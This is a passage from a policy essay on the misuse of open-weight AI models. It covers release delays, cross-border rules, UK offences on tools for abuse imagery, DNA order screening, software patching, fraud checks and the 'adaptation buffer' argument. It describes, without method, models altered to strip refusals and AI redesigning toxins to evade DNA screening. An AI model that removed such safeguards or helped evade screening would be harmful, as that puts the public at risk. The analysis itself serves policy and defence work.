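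Supporters of open weights reply that defenders gain too. The chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel said his engineers had tried using GLM-5.3 to find bugs and expected its low price to help defensive work. Fasano and colleagues also accept that defenders can benefit. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks the case for a ban is weaker because no serious attacks were publicly linked to GLM-5.3 in its first month.

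However, whether open models help defenders more than attackers depends partly on how quickly flawed products get updated. A browser developer can fix a flaw and send the update to millions of people within days. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a warning that older security cameras, door-access systems and building controls are much worse off because their owners often lose track of them and rarely install updates. An open model that finds flaws in such equipment may help attackers for years, even if it helps defenders more than attackers when the flaws are in browsers.

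Marginal risk also has a weakness as a rule for deciding on releases, because each release becomes part of the comparison for the next. Suppose a developer may publish any model that is no more than 10% more dangerous than the best open one. After ten releases, the best open model could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as at the start. Judging a model against a fixed limit avoids this. OpenAI used both standards for gpt-oss, checking whether the altered model reached the company's "High" level and how much risk it added beyond existing open models.

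An open-weight release cannot be undone, which is a good reason to delay it when more information is likely to arrive soon, but a weak reason to withhold a model indefinitely. Wrongly withholding a model can also do harm that is hard to undo, since researchers and small companies lose work they could have done in the meantime. The case for caution is strongest when a model has a new dangerous ability and no comparable open model exists. By that standard, GLM-5.3 deserved a longer delay than most releases.

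### Whether one country's rules can bind another's developers

A common objection to restrictions is that developers elsewhere will publish their models anyway. In June 2026, for example, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model from February. Fable 5 was stronger, but foreign nationals could use GLM-5.2 without permission.

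The objection applies especially strongly to an American rule on open weights. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model of late 2026 trailed the leading closed models by almost twice as much as the best Chinese one did. If American developers stopped publishing weights, most attackers would lose nothing, because they could already download a better Chinese model. A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would be no more effective against criminals, and would take the models away from law-abiding companies and hospitals.

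The EU's AI Act covers developers that offer models in Europe, wherever they are based, so a Chinese company that wants European customers has some reason to comply. But a developer with no European business could ignore a fine. The Commission's guidelines also let a developer avoid the Act's duties by clearly excluding the EU from a model's distribution and use. The duties may then pass to a European company that builds the model into a product. A person who downloads the weights from elsewhere for private use can disregard the exclusion.

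Another reply is that very few companies can train a leading model, so a rule would not need worldwide support. Nearly all the strongest open-weight models come from the United States and China, with Mistral in France the best-known exception. If those two governments agreed to make developers test models with safeguards removed and wait a minimum period before release, the rule would cover most of today's important models. Uuk reports that Brussels hopes for a global AI deal now that the US midterm elections are over. China has little reason to accept terms that protect American companies' closed models from cheaper competition, but criminals could also use a Chinese model to attack China's own banks, hospitals and power grids.

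Even without an international agreement, a rule in one country can give the world more time to fix software if that country's developers are ahead. If the best open model comes from a country with a mandatory three-month delay, and a foreign rival takes two months to match it, the world gets two extra months, but it gets none if the rival is already ahead. In late 2026, that leaves most of the decision about whether to delay to a few Chinese companies and their government.

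## Law on users and defences outside the model

A government that cannot influence a foreign developer can still punish people who misuse the developer's model and make their crimes harder to carry out. In April 2026, the UK passed a law against possessing AI models made to produce child sexual abuse imagery. The offence had not taken effect by late August, and police will rarely be able to detect such a model on a computer that stays offline. Screening DNA orders, patching software and checking payments work whichever model a criminal uses. But each of these defences has gaps, and most of the gaps cannot be fixed in the four to twelve months that open models usually take to match closed ones.

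### Acts, tools and possession

The simplest kind of law punishes the harmful act. Fraud is a crime whether someone writes scam emails by hand or with an altered model, so the law doesn't have to define an altered model, and there is usually a victim who can report the crime. But such a law applies only once someone has done harm or tried to.

A law against making or sharing altered models applies before anyone misuses them. Sharing is also easier to notice than private use, because uploaders have to tell others where to find their files. There are relatively few uploaders, and in Sokhansanj's count, twenty accounts supplied most of the downloads. But an uploader may be anonymous or live abroad, and copies stay in circulation after an arrest.

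A law against possession also covers someone who downloads an altered model and does not share it. Such a law is the hardest to enforce and the most likely to catch people with a lawful purpose, such as security researchers.

UK law now uses all these approaches against sexual images. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force an offence of creating, or asking someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult. The table compares this offence with related ones in England and Wales.

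| Subject of the offence | Creating an image | Making or supplying a tool | Possessing a tool | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indecent images of children | Yes | No | No | Since before generative AI |
| Fake intimate images of adults | Yes | No | No | 6 February 2026 |
| Tools for fake intimate images | No | Yes | No | 29 June 2026 |
| Tools for child sexual abuse images | No | Yes | Yes | Not by late August 2026 |

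Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, someone who makes or supplies a tool for creating fake intimate images faces up to three years in prison. The offence applies if a reasonable person would consider the tool to be for that use, even if its label says otherwise. Makers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent images of people who had not consented. Courts may have to decide whether a safeguard that users can easily remove counts as a reasonable step. The Home Office gave police guidance on the offence in October, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

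### The UK offence on models for abuse imagery

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April. Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The Act defines this as anything "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," child sexual abuse (CSA) images, including a program, electronic information or a service. A small adapter file could therefore count by itself, as could a website that runs the adapted model for others.

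The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who train ordinary image models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. Its example is an anonymous web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims. The government says the offence won't criminalise AI developers. Because the offence depends on purpose, a general image model would probably fall outside it even if some users misused the model.

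People accused of possession have a defence if they prove that someone sent them the model unasked and they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they had no cause to suspect what it was. Other defences cover work to prevent or investigate crime, the intelligence agencies, and the communications regulator Ofcom. A hosting company commits no offence if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it knows. The offence also applies to British nationals and companies that act abroad. Scotland and Northern Ireland get their own versions of the offence, and the Scottish one covers only photographs and realistic imitations of them, not drawings.

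Testers need a legal defence because checking whether a model can produce illegal images may mean producing some. Hanson (2025) argued in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that developers can't tell when safeguards fail without continuous testing. The Act therefore lets ministers create a defence for organisations they authorise. An independent researcher without authorisation would have to convince a court that the work was done to prevent crime.

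Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also extends an existing ban on manuals for child abusers to cover guides to creating abuse images. Neither this change nor the model offence was in force in the official text of 25 August 2026. Meanwhile, prosecutors rely on older laws against the images themselves. IBTimes UK's *Paedophile Who Used AI To Remove Children's Clothes in Photos Was Bailed* (2026) reports that a London court jailed a man in September 2026. TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yapay zekayla çocuk istismarına verilen 2 yıllık cezaya Londra Polisi tepki* reports that he received two years and four months, which the Metropolitan Police called disappointing. He appears to have been convicted of image offences.

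### How police find a model that runs offline

To find a model on an offline computer, police usually have to learn about its owner from something else the owner did, then search the machine. In a 2024 case, a man in Bolton who made abuse images with AI came to police attention when he offered to make some for an undercover officer in a chatroom. He had also shared images online and encouraged others to abuse children, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years for all his offences. Someone who makes images alone and never mentions them leaves investigators far fewer leads.

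The Act also now lets border officers make travellers unlock their devices if the officers reasonably suspect that the devices contain abuse material. A scan then takes about 15 seconds. In trials, officers scanned 44 devices with their owners' consent and got useful intelligence in 70% of cases. But the scan only looks for copies of images in a police database, so it would miss a new AI image, and it isn't designed to find models. A full forensic examination could find both, but it takes far longer and requires police to seize the device.

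The scale of offline use is therefore unknown. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The rise could partly reflect better searching, and the count leaves out images that their makers never shared.

The possession offence will probably be most useful after police have seized a computer. They could charge someone who had deleted the images but kept the model, or who had prepared a model of a particular child but not yet used it. The supply offence may deter more people because it applies to the few who sell or host models, and they have to advertise.

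### Comparable rules in other countries

The EU's ban on AI systems that generate such images, in force since 2 December 2026, applies to companies that offer or use the systems, not to private individuals. In June 2025, the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position on a new directive that included a criminal offence covering systems designed or adapted mainly for child sexual abuse. In July 2025, Kate Chaney, an independent Australian MP, introduced a bill that would make it a crime to download or supply such tools.

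A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child abuse imagery. It doesn't cover possession, and a developer can avoid liability by showing any other purpose. The state attorney general enforces it with civil penalties rather than prison.

American constitutional law may make a ban on possession difficult. In 1969, the US Supreme Court ruled that people may keep obscene material at home, though it later allowed states to ban possession of abuse images of real children. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin applied the 1969 ruling to the case of a man accused of making obscene images of children with the image model Stable Diffusion. The judge dismissed the possession charge but let the charges of producing and distributing the images proceed. If someone may lawfully keep such an image at home, a ban on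 keeping the model that made it looks even harder to defend. British law offers no such protection. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) explores what this difference means for investigators.

### Whether possession offences could cover general-purpose models

A ban on possessing models trained specifically to produce child abuse imagery would affect honest people very little, because such models have almost no lawful use. However, language models that never refuse have lawful uses. Hugging Face's defenders used an open model during an attack because closed models hindered their work.

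It would also be hard to define what is banned. A law covering any copy of a model that answered more than half of a standard set of harmful requests might include some unaltered models. It might also include the hospital's discharge-letter model, if fine-tuning had weakened its refusals. A ban on deliberately removing refusals would not cover the hospital, but prosecutors would have to prove why somebody fine-tuned a model.

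Existing laws deal with general-purpose tools by making liability depend on intent. In England and Wales, it is an offence to possess an article, including a computer program, for use in fraud. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers people who make or obtain a program intending to use it for hacking, or who supply one believing it is likely to be used for hacking. An altered GLM-5.3 could count under either law. An uploader who advertised it to ransomware gangs would be at much greater legal risk than one who offered it for research.

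These laws avoid punishing researchers, but prosecutors need evidence of what the owner intended, such as messages or a list of targets. A broader possession offence would make prosecution easier after a search, but it would not make offline models easier to find, so it would add little deterrence. It would also put lawful users at risk of prosecution.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus needs materials as well as instructions, and a model can't make DNA. A laboratory can assemble some viruses from pieces of DNA that companies make to order, as Canadian researchers showed in 2017 with horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that powerful models on local hardware have ended any hope of detecting their misuse for weapons or enforcing their safeguards, but the company that receives an order for DNA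 can see it, even if the buyer runs the model on a home computer.

A DNA synthesis company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If part of it matches, a specialist reviews the order and asks who the customer is and why they need the DNA. The company can refuse to make it, whatever the customer's AI model advised. Screening does nothing against chemical weapons, or against pathogens and toxins that someone obtains from nature.

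Many of the largest DNA synthesis companies screen orders voluntarily. Members of their main association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, say they account for about 80% of the world market. A customer can still look for a company outside the consortium, and companies that do screen can miss dangerous orders. In a 2024 test approved by the FBI, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the DNA.

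AI can also help attackers disguise an order. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that their DNA differed enough from the originals to evade some screening software. The researchers worked with the software's makers on an update, and the updated software detected about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening companies could install the update as soon as it was ready.

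Screening rules remain patchy. A 2024 US framework required recipients of federal research money, but not private buyers, to buy from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, but EU laws commonly take years to negotiate and apply. In late 2026, screening was probably a serious obstacle to a beginner ordering from a major company, and a smaller one to a trained biologist who knew how to split an order among several companies.

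Benchtop synthesisers create a further gap, similar to the problem with home computers, because they let a laboratory make its own DNA. At present they mostly make short pieces that someone then has to join together. The manufacturer can build screening into the machine, but owners may be able to disable it. If these machines become cheap and can make longer pieces, screening by DNA companies will matter less.

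### Finding and repairing software flaws

A hacking model is less useful when the software it attacks has fewer flaws. Anthropic applied this principle in Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Partners look for and fix flaws in their own code before attackers get a comparable model.

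Each repair protects against attacks by human hackers as well as by any AI model. But once a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it, write a repair that breaks nothing else and get users to install it. AI speeds up discovery more than these later steps. When the project began, more than 99% of the flaws that Anthropic's researchers had found were still unrepaired. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they may be unable to handle a hundred valid reports in a week.

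Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. An attacker may need only hours to use a known flaw, as the Chrome exploits built with GLM-5.3-Flash showed. Anyone who hasn't installed the update by then is more exposed than before. The project's partners are mostly large organisations, so a hospital with an old scanner benefits only if the scanner's manufacturer issues an update and someone installs it.

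### Checks against fraud and impersonation

A model can make a fraudulent message more convincing, but the victim still has to hand over money or access. Passkeys can prevent one common way of losing access, which is typing a password into a fake website. A passkey is a secret that the user's device stores and uses only to sign in to the genuine site, so even a perfect imitation of a bank's email can't trick the user into entering it elsewhere. But many services let customers sign in with a password or recover an account by phone, and fraudsters target those routes instead.

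Banks can also check payments. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to check whether the payee name a customer enters matches the account before making a transfer. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. The UK scheme doesn't cover international payments or purchases made in cryptocurrency.

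Companies can defeat some elaborate frauds with a simple rule, such as requiring employees to call a colleague back on a known number before sending money. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which everyone else was an AI-generated imitation of a colleague. Calling one of those colleagues back would probably have exposed the fraud.

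AI weakens some identity checks and makes them more necessary. Many banks accept a picture of a document and a short video of the applicant's face, and image models can fake both. Cheap models also allow many more attempts. If checks stop 90% of attempted frauds, a tenfold rise in attempts leads to the same losses as the original number of attempts would have without checks.

### The case for adaptation

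In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a general case for these defences. They argue that controlling which AI systems people develop and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They therefore call for adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from an AI capability at a given level of spread.

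They group the possible measures by whether they avoid, defend against or remedy a harmful use. A criminal penalty may persuade someone not to attempt a crime, DNA screening may stop the attempt from succeeding, and a bank's refund limits the damage to the victim. One way to put this is

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Halving each of the three factors would cut the harm to an eighth, so several mediocre measures can achieve as much as one very good one. This helps with open-weight models, for which no very good measure exists.

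In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes the best AI ability at any moment from a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner hack a power grid. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so governments can watch the few companies that do it. But building a model with a fixed ability gets cheaper every year, so a lasting ban on that ability would have to cover more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

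Toner proposes treating the period before an AI ability spreads as an adaptation buffer, in which society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen this buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Toner's examples of preparation include training for companies that run critical infrastructure, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many pathogens.

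### Whether four to twelve months is enough

Toner wrote that an ability that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip within "a couple of years". Epoch AI estimates a lag of 6 to 12 months for a single graphics card, though the lag in practical use may be closer to Toner's figure. AISI estimates 4 to 7 months for hacking with the largest open models. These lags start from a closed model's release, so defenders who get access before release have some extra time.

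Project Glasswing is the clearest test so far. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days after the project began. Suppose that defenders find a flaw on the first day and take 90 days to publish a repair, which is the deadline that Google's security researchers usually set. That leaves 53 days for users to install it. If half the remaining vulnerable machines get the update in every period of *h* days, then

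share still vulnerable = 0.5^((buffer − 90) ÷ *h*)

The table uses assumed values of *h* and also shows the result for a buffer of a full year.

| Type of machine | *h* | Still vulnerable after 143 days | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 7 days | 0.5% | Almost none |
| Ordinary office computer | 30 days | 29% | 0.2% |
| Old camera or building controller | 180 days | 82% | 35% |

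Five months is thus enough to protect most browser users from a flaw found at the start, but not enough to protect offices. Even a year leaves many old devices exposed. The estimate is optimistic because defenders find many flaws after the first day, and some old devices never get an update.

Companies that already screen DNA orders can update their software within months, but getting the remaining companies to start would usually take a law, and laws are slow to come into force. In February 2025 the British government announced an offence covering AI models that generate abuse images, and almost 19 months later the offence was still not in force. A government that waits for a dangerous ability to appear before drafting a law will normally not have that law in force before the buffer ends.

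The time to prepare defences against biological misuse may already have run out. In 2025, Toner thought that work on defences should start at once because models were close to helping beginners create known pathogens. That July, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as able to give such help, as a precaution and without firm proof. If the usual lags apply, large open models reached that level between late 2025 and early 2026, and models that run on a single graphics card reached it by summer 2026. These dates are uncertain because the lags come mostly from tests of other skills, but mandatory screening should have been in place before them.

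### Harms that favour the attacker

Some harms may favour the attacker however long the buffer is, because defenders have no good way to use the extra time. An attacker needs to release a contagious virus only once, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people. Similarly, people can't change their faces to stop a classmate from making fake nude pictures of them.

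Some defences don't depend on the attacker's method. Good ventilation and masks slow the spread of many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has yet designed, and governments can improve ventilation and stockpile masks without knowing which model an attacker will use. A pandemic attack also has many stages, from obtaining the DNA to growing and spreading the virus, and a defence that blocks any one of them can stop the attack.

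Defenders may also have better models than attackers. A defender who searches a program with this year's best closed model can find flaws before attackers using last year's equivalent do. Toner accepts this argument only in part. A head start helps more with software, where a repair can reach millions of machines in days, than with vaccines, which need trials and factories.

The objection doesn't make permanent restriction feasible either. If a given AI capability keeps getting cheaper to obtain, a ban will eventually fail, and a country that relied on the ban will be less prepared. Toner admits that adaptation might also fail, especially if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive at once. A short delay before release is easier to justify for harms where attackers have the advantage, but only if someone uses the time to build defences. Delay would achieve little against fake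 sexual images, because people already have capable image models on their computers. Most of the remaining protection comes from removing the images quickly and punishing the people who make or share them.
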